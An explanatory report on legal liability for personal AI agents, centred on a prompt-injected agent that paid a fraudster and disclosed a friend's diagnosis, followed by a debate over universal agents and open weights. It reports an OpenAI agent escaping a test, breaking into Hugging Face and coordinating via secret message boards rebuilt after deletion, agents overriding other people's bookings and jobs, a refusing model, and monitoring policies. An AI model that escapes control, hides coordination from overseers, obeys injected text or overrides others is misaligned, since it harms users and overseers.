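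Lawyers disagree about how much of this is settled. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (Goodwin, 2026), a law firm's analysis, calls disputes between users and banks "largely settled". According to Goodwin, a customer who shares her login with a person or an AI bears the consequences, unless she has told the bank that she has withdrawn access or the bank broke its own security procedures. *Agentic AI Payments* (Goldberg and Lynham, 2026), a white paper produced with the Consumer Bankers Association, treats as unsettled whether letting an agent into an account counts as handing over the means of access. Goodwin is probably right about ordinary mistakes, since the customer loses whether the agent is a tool or resembles a person. The uncertainty matters mainly when an attacker controls the agent.

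If she had paid by credit card, she would have one more argument. Goodwin explains that a cardholder can dispute goods that she didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed, and that the merchant usually bears the loss. That would help with an unwanted blender but not with a gift to a supposed brother, because the gift isn't a purchase.

An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee in June 2026 proposed liability rules for unauthorised transfers and for "fraudulently induced" ones, a category the regulation lacks. Those rules might have covered the woman. At a House hearing in September, lawmakers asked what identity checks are needed when software starts a payment, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026).

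### Whether the agent may use the account at all

The woman probably broke her bank's terms when she gave the agent her password. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that most banks require customers to log in themselves, so an agent that logs in for them breaks the rules even with their consent. Morgan Stanley has begun blocking outside agents, according to unnamed sources, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi are restricting them. The sources also described agents that seemed to act independently of their users' instructions, though a Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank hadn't observed "rogue AI agents" on its platforms.

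She could lose the account for breaking the terms. That shouldn't by itself increase her share of an unauthorised loss, because a bank's contract can't take away the protection the Act gives her. Mills reports that many banks can't tell whether a user directed what an agent did, which could make it hard for a bank to prove authorisation. But if a court treats the agent like the cousin, the bank needs to show only that she handed over her password.

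Most banks allow or are moving towards read-only access, which would have prevented the transfer. But she currently has no federal right to such access that she can enforce in practice. The CFPB finished a rule in October 2024 that would have required banks to share customers' data with services the customers choose. A court suspended the rule's compliance dates on October 29, 2025, according to the CFPB's *Personal financial data rights*. Cozen O'Connor's *Section 1033 Compliance Date* (2026) notes that the first deadline, April 1, 2026, passed with the court still barring the agency from enforcing the rule.

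In August, the CFPB sent a replacement proposal for White House review without making its contents public (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review*, 2026). PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026) reports that the agency is moving to lift the ban on charging outside services for data access. A company with millions of users could negotiate or absorb such fees, but a household running its own agent might find that no bank offers it a connection.

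### Agreements the agent makes

An agent can also commit its user to a contract. Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no human knew of it or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person, so an agent that accepts a low offer for a keyboard, as Matt Robb's did, may bind its user to the sale. The drafters finished the model law in 1999, with much simpler programs in mind.

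The same law lets a person undo some mistakes. If she types 100 instead of 10 in a shop's automated ordering system and gets no chance to correct it, she can generally cancel the order as long as she acts quickly and returns what she received. This covers only her own mistakes, not her agent's. Wilson Sonsini's *Agentic Payments Playbook* (2025) lists this law alongside older principles of agency law, under which people are responsible for what a representative does within actual or apparent authority. Those principles fit software imperfectly because they assume the representative can also be sued.

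### The people who made the parts

The woman might blame OpenClaw's developers for software that let a stranger's email lead to a payment, or the model's developer for a model that treated the email as genuine. Both claims would be difficult in the US. Open-source licences usually offer software "as is" and disclaim liability, and courts often refuse to award damages for careless work that causes only financial loss. She would also have to show whether the agent software or the model failed, since with different agent software the same model might have needed her confirmation to pay.

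A user would have a stronger claim if a company hosted her agent, because she could argue that the company promised to act within her instructions and failed. Nobody makes that promise to a user who assembles an agent herself from free parts. Goodwin considers disputes between users and the companies that provide agents that make payments to be the real legal risk, because no statute settles them. Courts would have to look at what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

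The skill's author is liable if the skill was built to steal. TechRadar's *Here are the OpenClaw security risks you should know about* describes a skill called "What Would Elon Do?", which someone had artificially pushed to the top of OpenClaw's skill marketplace. Cisco found that the skill sent users' data to an outside server. Such an author has committed a crime but may be impossible to identify. An honest author who forgot to add a confirmation step would be easier to find, but is protected by much the same licence terms and limits on damages as OpenClaw's authors. OpenClaw can also search for and install skills by itself, so the woman may not have chosen the skill herself.

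Since January 1, 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The plaintiff still needs a valid claim on other grounds. Because the rule covers users, if the friend sued the woman in California, she couldn't argue in her defence that the agent had acted on its own.

### The friend's diagnosis in the United States

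The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, binds health insurers, most healthcare providers and the companies that handle data for them. When a patient has her clinic send her records to an app she has chosen, HIPAA usually stops applying to the app's copy, because the app's developer is providing a service to her and not to the clinic. HIPAA also doesn't cover a diagnosis that a friend reveals in an ordinary email.

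The Federal Trade Commission's Health Breach Notification Rule fills part of this gap. It covers companies outside HIPAA that offer "personal health records", which are electronic health records that can draw on several sources and are managed mainly for the individual. Amendments that took effect in 2024 make clear that the rule covers many health apps, and that a breach includes sharing data without the person's permission as well as hacking. After a breach, the company must notify the people affected, the commission and sometimes the media. In the first case under the rule, in 2023, the prescription discount service GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million after sharing users' health information with advertisers.

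A company whose hosted agent combines a clinic's records with data from a sleep ring could well fall under this rule. But the rule is unlikely to help the friend. With a fully local agent, no company keeps the records, and the woman is a private individual. The diagnosis also wasn't in a health record managed for the friend.

That leaves an ordinary lawsuit against the woman. In most states, a claim for disclosing private facts requires publicity, and a note to one person usually isn't enough. The friend could argue that the woman was careless in giving an agent access to other people's secrets, but courts are reluctant to compensate distress without physical injury or financial loss. If the fraudster used the diagnosis to extort money from the friend, she would at least have a financial loss to claim.

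### The household exemption in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) looks more promising for the friend because it gives health data special protection and allows compensation for distress. But it doesn't apply when an individual handles data in a "purely personal or household activity". Without this exemption, people would have legal duties to everyone whose contact details they keep.

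Two decisions by the EU's Court of Justice show where the exemption ends. In 2003, the court ruled against Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer who had written on a website that a colleague had injured her foot and was working half-time. The exemption didn't apply because anyone on the internet could read the page. The court also treated the foot injury as health data. In 2014, the court held that a home security camera filming the public street also fell outside the exemption.

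The exemption would probably protect the woman, because her agent sent one private note. If the agent had put the same words on a public fundraising page, she would be in much the same position as Lindqvist. She would also lose the exemption for any work the agent does for her business, such as answering clients.

The exemption doesn't extend to companies that provide the means for household processing. If a company had hosted the woman's agent, even with the same open-weight model, it would have duties for the data it processed. The friend could complain about the company to a data protection authority and might claim compensation. Developers of software that runs on the woman's own computer generally aren't responsible under the GDPR for data they never handle. A fully local agent therefore protects the friend's message from an AI company but also leaves her no such company to hold to account.

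### What regulators have told users

On February 12, 2026, the Dutch data protection authority warned the public that OpenClaw and similar agents were a "Trojan horse" and urged users and companies to keep them off sensitive systems, according to MLex's *Autonomous AI agents expose users to cyber dangers, Dutch data watchdog warns* (2026). PPC Land's *Dutch authority flags open source AI agents as a trojan horse* lists data breaches, account takeovers and unauthorised remote access among the risks the authority named. The warning is only advice, so the woman broke no rule by ignoring it, but it may still matter in a dispute about whether she was careful.

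Britain's and Spain's data protection authorities also published papers on agents in early 2026. Both papers mainly address organisations, which remain responsible for personal data when an agent processes it. The papers help a company decide whether to give its staff an agent, but contain little guidance for households.

In March 2026, China's national cybersecurity response centre warned about OpenClaw's security, and the government reportedly told state agencies and state-owned companies, including large banks, not to install it on office computers. Private users could still run it at home. At about the same time, some local governments, including a district of Shenzhen, were offering subsidies to businesses building on OpenClaw.

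Congress hasn't passed a general law on AI agents. CAISI, the federal body that tests AI models, began an initiative on agent standards in February, but such standards are voluntary.

### The EU AI Act and open models

The AI Act's open-source exemptions cover much of the woman's setup. The Act largely exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are prohibited, high-risk or subject to the transparency rules. Since August 2026, those rules have required that people be told when they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. An agent that chats with strangers could fall under them even if its code is open source. The woman has no duties under the Act as a user because she runs the agent for personal purposes.

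Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the EU AI Act since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Developers of open-source models can skip the technical documentation but must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. This exemption applies only if the licence lets people use, change and share the model freely. Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open includes some commercial terms, which may disqualify the model under the Commission's guidelines.

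The exemption also doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token of text. Muse Spark Open, with 42 billion active parameters, would therefore reach the threshold at:

10^25 ÷ (6 × 42 billion) ≈ 40 trillion tokens

That is within the range of recent large models. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce systemic risks, whether the weights are open or closed. In an answer published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the Dutch government lists far-reaching autonomy and the ability to interact with other software and hardware as possible sources of systemic risk. Both describe a personal agent fairly well.

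Someone who modifies a model can take over the provider's duties, but only after a great deal of further training. The Commission's guidelines set the usual threshold at a third of the computing used to train the original. By the earlier estimate, removing Muse Spark Open's safeguards would take 16 processors about ten hours, or about 2 × 10^20 operations if each processor does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the threshold is more than 14,000 times that. A stranger who strips out the safeguards and publishes the result would therefore not normally become the provider of the altered model, nor would someone who only compresses it, since that involves no training.

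None of this would repay the woman or the friend. The Commission enforces the Act's rules for AI models, and those rules don't give individuals a claim for damages.

### Product liability after December 9, 2026

The EU's new Product Liability Directive is the rule most likely to let someone sue a software maker without proving carelessness. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies through each country's national law to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person has to show a defect, damage and that the defect caused the damage, but a court can presume some of this when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to supply security updates that were within its control.

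The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This exempts a volunteer who writes a skill for fun, and probably a non-profit foundation that gives OpenClaw away. But a company that sells a home computer with OpenClaw preinstalled would be liable for defects in the free software too. It is debatable whether Meta supplies Muse Spark Open commercially, because the weights are free for many developers but the licence has commercial terms.

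Even if a manufacturer were liable, the directive wouldn't cover the losses in this case. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and destroyed or corrupted private data, such as deleted family photographs. It doesn't cover violations of privacy or purely financial losses, such as the woman's $2,000. The friend could claim only if the disclosure made her ill.

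The Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI when someone was at fault, but withdrew it in 2025. Claims based on fault therefore still depend on each country's law.

### Gaps the case reveals

Most of these rules assume that a company holds the data, sells the product or runs the service. With a hosted agent, one company may do all three. In the woman's setup, these roles are split among a foundation, a model developer, a skill author and herself. Only she knew about the friend's illness and could have kept the agent away from the message. The law leaves her with most of the responsibility, though she may be the least able of the four to judge whether the agent was safe.

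Open weights are only part of the reason. If the user had run OpenClaw with a closed model, she would still have given away her own password, installed the skill herself and lost the $2,000. The model's host would have had duties for the data it processed, but the mistake would still have happened in her software. Open weights matter more when someone has altered the model, because the original developer can blame the alteration and whoever made it may be anonymous.

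Proving who is at fault is also difficult. Jin and colleagues list tracing an agent's actions back to their cause as an open challenge for OpenClaw. To show that the skill was at fault, the woman would need logs of which email the model read, what it requested and what the skill did. Those logs are on her own computer, so the bank could argue that she or the agent had changed them. The friend would need a court order to see them.

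The payment industry is working on better records, mostly for companies. Visa requires providers of paying agents to register, verify the user's instruction and keep transaction records, as Goodwin describes. FS Vector's *Agentic Payments* describes a proposal by Meta and an industry coalition for "intent mandates", which set out what a user has authorised an agent to do. If banks accepted such a mandate from software running at home, one limited to "groceries, up to $100" could have stopped the transfer before any dispute over Regulation E arose. It would not have protected the friend, because the agent could still have sent the note. The friend's most direct claim is against the woman, and it would probably fail in most US states.

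## The dispute over giving everyone such an agent

If the friend had also had an agent, the woman's agent could have checked with it whether the friend was really in hospital before sending anyone $2,000. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, expects many of the dangers of powerful AI to shrink in this way once everyone has it. He set out his reasons in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone* on August 10, 2026. He wants everyone to have "superintelligence", AI more capable than people, as a personal agent that works around the clock on their health, money, careers and relationships.

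### Zuckerberg's argument

1. People have different values, so no single AI system could be benevolent to everyone. It would have to favour some people's values over others'.
2. If a few people, companies or governments controlled superintelligence, or if an AI did, everyone else would be worse off. The most dangerous case is a leading lab that trains powerful models and keeps them for itself.
3. Each person should therefore have an agent that pursues that person's goals, within legal and safety limits, instead of its maker's values.
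4. Agents with competing aims will check one another, as rival businesses and democratic institutions do.
5. People won't trust an agent with their private lives if it acts against them. If billions of people use and scrutinise such agents, developers must have solved the problem of aligning AI with individuals' interests.
6. Open models help to distribute this power, so restricting them would be a mistake.

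The third step has a real grievance behind it. Zuckerberg mentions a leading model that refused to help with a letter to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardised testing is unethical, and few people would want an agent that does this.

The first five steps don't depend on open weights, because billions of loyal agents could all run on Meta's servers. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has argued for decentralised AI for decades, shares Zuckerberg's goal but objected to this version of it on the same day. He argued that balancing power among a system's users does not balance power over the system itself. Shimabukuro (2026) quotes him calling Meta's plan "home ownership in a company town".

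Publishing Meta's best models would partly answer Goertzel, but Zuckerberg has not promised that. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", as Nolan (2025) reports in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*. The 2026 essay promises only "some" open models, and in October Meta kept its strongest model, Muse Wonder, closed. People can use Muse Wonder through Meta's agent, but they don't control it.

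Some critics doubt Zuckerberg's sincerity. Dave Lee of Bloomberg, quoted in The Week's round-up of reactions, *Meta*, thinks Meta lacks an all-powerful closed model only because it "failed to build a competitive one". Adam Thierer, in National Review, welcomed the essay's optimism. Zuckerberg's motives help predict what Meta will do, but they don't determine whether the argument is right.

### Can users tell when an agent fails them?

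The fifth step works only if people notice the failures that matter. They would notice a flight booked to the wrong city, but a bad deal is harder to spot.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real belongings. Agents bought and sold items for 69 Anthropic employees, who couldn't intervene once trading began. In two of the four parallel markets, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The same item sold for $3.64 more on average when Opus was the seller, and the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

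The employees didn't seem to notice, rating Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily arise by chance. These employees could at least compare the results side by side, which someone with one agent can't do.

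The group was small, the sums were modest, and Haiku was a weak negotiator rather than a disloyal one. But an agent that quietly gave away a few dollars on each sale to benefit its maker would look much the same to its user.

Severe failures may be too rare for users to learn from. If agents seriously harmed one in 10,000 of 3 billion users each year, they would harm 300,000 people a year. Yet someone who knows 150 other users would have only about a 1.5% chance each year of knowing a victim, so adoption could keep growing.

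Billions of people also use products they have doubts about. In Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, describes Meta's existing apps as "more tolerated than they are admired". The apps' popularity is not evidence that Meta aligned them with their users' interests.

Zuckerberg writes that people would be "using and scrutinizing" their agents, and this scrutiny could reveal what individual users miss. A researcher who ran the same sale through hundreds of agents would detect a $3.64 difference. Open weights would make such tests easier, but having many users would not provide this evidence without the tests.

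### Loyalty to users and duties to others

An agent can serve its user perfectly and still wrong someone else. For example, an agent that monitors a woman at her husband's request is fully aligned with his goals. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* cites an agent that reportedly cancelled other people's gym reservations to get its user into a class.

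Zuckerberg accepts that agents need legal and safety limits. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg's AI Future* points out that Meta or some other institution will have to define them. An agent will therefore still reflect its maker's values through those limits, unless the model has open weights and the user trains the limits away.

Agents can also treat other people badly when nobody intends it. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving a whole group with a team of agents, one for each person. In one set of tests, groups of 4, 8 or 16 people shared a food order or a booking, and one person had a particular request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the teams, even though the agents in a team could message one another.

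In 65% to 77% of team runs, depending on the model, at least one agent overrode the request, for example by removing an item the person had asked for. Much of the failure seems to have come from agents ordering too early. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but in roughly a third to a half of runs it ordered before reading the request. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed runs with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With the rule, Claude Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of reruns, compared with 46% without it.

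These results suggest that agents need shared rules to work well together, and that competition alone won't supply them. Serious Insights makes a similar point about democracy, where checks and balances depend on courts, enforceable rights and other institutions that people designed. The results don't show that one system should act for everyone, since the tests involved small groups and simple errands, and the successful rule left each person with their own agent.

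How an agent treats other people also depends on its model. When agents shared a computing budget, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about 4 to 7 times per run. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value than other runs of the same scenario, so the interference wasn't simply a malfunction. A user who wanted a ruthless agent could choose a model that behaves this way or train an open model to do so.

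Brandtzaeg (2026) objects more broadly, in *No Zuckerberg, The Future is Not Just For Individuals*, that people who rely on agents may stop needing the neighbours and acquaintances who once gave them advice and favours. Those neighbours and acquaintances also expected things of them, which an agent designed to serve its user doesn't do. Each user might be better off even as ties between people weaken.

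### When defence keeps pace with attack

Zuckerberg supports the fourth step with two analogies. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when wrong, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today. Similarly, one person with a superintelligent security expert could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, the experts would make every system harder to break into.

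The first analogy is stronger, because a court has a judge and lets each side answer the other. A tenant who now faces her landlord's lawyers alone would gain a great deal from an agent. Serious Insights warns that cheap legal work might instead flood the courts with claims, favouring whoever could afford to check them. No judge oversees a break-in, and an attacker needs to find only one weakness, while a defender has to protect everything.

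Defenders also have to get repairs installed. Suppose both sides find the same flaw on the same day, a repair is available at once, and half of the machines still at risk install it each month. If attackers need three months to exploit the flaw, the share still exposed when they are ready is:

0.5^3 = 12.5%

If AI lets attackers exploit the flaw in a day, about 98% of machines are still exposed. Defenders can catch up if AI also speeds up installation of the repair. If half of the unrepaired machines installed it each day, the share still exposed after one day would fall to 50%.

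Defenders therefore keep up best where one company can update everyone at once, as with a web browser or a hosted agent. They fall behind on old routers, in small firms with no technical staff, and on home agents whose owners never hear about a flaw. Zuckerberg expects defenders to gain a permanent advantage once AI can make most of the world's code verifiably secure. That could remove many flaws in ordinary software, but it wouldn't end prompt injection, which doesn't need a flaw in the code.

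An attack on the model library Hugging Face is probably the best recent evidence for Zuckerberg's side. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of the company's infrastructure, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Staff first tried to analyse the attack logs with leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked their requests, which contained real attack commands. The company then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, according to its account quoted in The Stack. President Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks concluded that the guardrails "actually impaired defensive security" (Fortune, 2026).

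The case shows that defenders need models that will handle hostile material. Open-weight models meet that need, but a hosted service for verified defenders could too. Platformer reports that OpenAI was giving selected defenders access to GPT-5.6 Sol that August. GLM-5.2 helped investigate the break-in, which is easier than preventing one. The attacker was an OpenAI agent that had escaped from a test, so closed weights didn't prevent the attack either.

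Biology may favour attackers much more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on the company's website in July that a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a dangerous virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. Zuckerberg replies that such attacks have been possible for decades but have rarely been a significant problem. He would control physical materials, speed up the development of treatments, and change strategy "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge".

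Newton objects that this offers no answer to "a harm we can't iterate our way out of", such as an engineered pandemic. The objection is especially strong for open weights, because Meta could change its strategy after the first attack but couldn't withdraw the copies people had already downloaded.

### Unequal agents and unequal computing

Zuckerberg also expects defenders to have more computing power than attackers, which would let them get more intelligence from the same models. That is plausible for a government or a large bank, but a household could easily have less than the criminals who target it. Zuckerberg promises a free version for billions of people and an auction for those who want more computing power. Brandtzaeg objects that auctions allocate resources by purchasing power rather than need.

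In Project Deal, better agents got better prices. When an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both sides had Opus. The goods weren't always the same, which may explain part of the gap. But for items that sold more than once, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Instructions to bargain hard made no significant difference, so users with the weaker agent couldn't easily make up for the disadvantage.

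A tenant with no lawyer still gains from a free agent, but how much she gains depends on what her landlord can buy, so giving everyone a basic agent wouldn't make the two of them equal.

Zuckerberg also accepts in the essay that an AI system that improves itself might get 100 times as much intelligence from the same computing power. He proposes building enough computing capacity for the "significant majority" of it to serve people's own goals. By his own figure, that might not be enough. If a self-improving system had 1% of the world's computing power and used it 100 times as efficiently as everyone else, it would have 100 units of effective power against 99 for the rest. The balance of power would survive only if the same improvements quickly reached everyone else's agents.

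### How independent are millions of copies?

Agents can check one another only if they don't all make the same mistakes. Suppose three agents examine a contract, and each misses a hidden trap 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three miss it in 1 of 1,000 contracts. If they are copies of one model reading the same text, they might all miss it in almost 100 of 1,000.

There are few models to choose from. *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* counts six major labs, in three countries, whose open-weight models compete with the leading models. Even including closed models, billions of agents could depend on a few dozen models.

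Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, showed that copies of one model can crowd onto the same resource. They gave each of 16 agents a job to run on one of two simulated servers. One server could handle six jobs per round and the other two. When the agents could see how many requests each server had received, all 16 chose the larger one first. The ten it turned away all switched to the smaller one, and the eight still waiting all went back to the larger one. This happened in all 12 groups. If an airline cancelled a flight, personal agents might similarly rush for the same replacement seats.

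Accurate information didn't solve the problem. In another test, nine agents running Claude Haiku 5.5 learned that a failed server was working again, and all nine chose it in each of 24 trials. They completed six jobs but could have completed eight by splitting up.

When Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a different number, without saying what it was for, agents running two of the models spread out and completed more jobs. Personal agents have different memories and users, which might have a similar effect. But those differences may not matter for a given decision, since two agents that hold information about entirely different families can still be deceived by the same email.

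Using models from several companies gives limited protection, because attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 in the prompt injection competition often worked on the other models too. Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, may make models more alike by passing on mistakes. Zuckerberg wants to protect the practice because open models depend on it.

Agents may also work together when people want them to check one another. Platformer reports that OpenAI found the agents behind the Hugging Face attack had set up secret message boards to coordinate their escape from the test, then rebuilt the boards after OpenAI deleted them. These agents shared a task, unlike two people's personal agents, but the case shows that having many agents doesn't guarantee that any of them will report the others.

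### The competing release policies

One policy option is to host the agents and monitor them. OpenAI has adopted a version of this for its own work. In August 2026, it announced "universal monitoring" of "all agentic applications" as part of stricter security for its then-unreleased model Astra. The case for monitoring customers' agents too is that a host can link evidence across many conversations, as Anthropic did when it uncovered the dating fraud, and can fix a faulty model for all users overnight.

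The best objection is that the host may fail or abuse its position. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter, warns that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure" and that such models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. More than 270 organisations had signed it by August 3, including Meta and OpenAI. The letter also concedes that altered copies of open models are hard to trace.

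Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* proposes releasing weights in stages, with stricter conditions for more capable models and some weights available only to verified users for approved purposes. If developers also removed the safeguards from copies of their models for testing, this policy wouldn't depend on those safeguards surviving. Anyone could still download weaker models, including most that run on a laptop.

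But a single leak makes a restricted release public. If 1,000 verified users each had a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be:

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

A rival could also publish a model as capable as the one a careful developer held back. *Beyond the Binary*, a 2026 Centre for Future Generations report on open-weight models, found no commonly adopted standard for when or how developers should release advanced models openly.

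One proposal is to restrict models above a capability threshold. Amodei opposes a ban on open weights and calls open models without dangerous abilities "a public good". He wants mandatory tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in June he had proposed audits of models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and government power to shut down models that pose unacceptable risks. This policy would focus on the few models that could do the most harm and use test results to determine whether open weights add to the danger.

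The main difficulty, which Amodei acknowledges, is that the tests would have to be global and China would have to agree. He thinks limited cooperation is possible because biological weapons threaten China too. A threshold based on computation could miss capable models, since distillation can produce them with much less computation. Restrictions would also affect legitimate users. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that professionals may need open models to work with sensitive data and carry out authorised security testing.

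**Goertzel wants users to own the whole agent**, independent of large companies, including Meta. The Lifeboat Foundation's notice for his 2026 talk describes AI that learns from its user's own data and runs on personal devices or a peer-to-peer network, without a subscription. No company could then read the user's data, raise the price or withdraw the agent. This answers Zuckerberg's worry about concentrated power more fully than the other proposals, including Meta's own plan.

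It also leaves the wife of a controlling husband with the least protection, because no AI company could notice what his agent was doing or stop it. Such agents would still need a capable model, and users currently depend mostly on a few large developers to train one and give it away. Those developers can stop publishing new versions.

### Where the positions part

Zuckerberg and Amodei disagree about which abilities are dangerous in private hands. Zuckerberg thinks hacking skills become safer when everyone has them, but he is less certain about biology. Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders. Meta has its own reason to take the biological risk seriously, because it judged that the first Muse Spark was probably "high risk" in chemistry and biology before it added safeguards. None of the policies would hold back a model because it can work out someone's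 address from delivery receipts. A threshold strict enough to do that would also rule out useful personal agents.

The two sides also disagree about how long closed models will stay ahead. If the lead lasts six months and half of the remaining vulnerable machines install a patch each month, about 1.6% of the machines that were vulnerable at the start will still be exposed when an open model catches up. A three-month lead would leave 12.5%. Developing a defence against a biological virus takes years, so neither lead would be long enough.

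Closed models have recently held only short leads over open-weight ones. In 2025, DeepSeek's open-weight models nearly caught up again with new closed models within months, according to the Centre for Future Generations. In July 2026, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Zuckerberg writes that rivals copy innovations within months. Amodei hopes to lengthen the lead by restricting China's access to chips and cracking down on large-scale distillation.

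The remaining disagreement is about whether companies or individuals are more likely to abuse personal data. Companies hold data on far more people and have a financial reason to use it. When Zuckerberg published his essay, Meta's policies let it train on nearly every interaction with its Meta AI assistant, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg*. Tech Policy Press warns that advertisers could pay a free assistant to steer its user. Brandtzaeg notes that a New Mexico jury found Meta had misled users about the safety of its platforms, and that the company faced $942 million in penalties and payments in the case.

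A private individual usually has fewer victims, but may know them well and live with them. No one seems to have measured the two kinds of abuse on the same scale, and protection against one can make the other easier. For example, if Meta builds the private mode that Zuckerberg promises, Meta will be unable to see a wife's plans to leave her husband, but it will also be unable to see the husband's instructions to his agent to watch for those plans.
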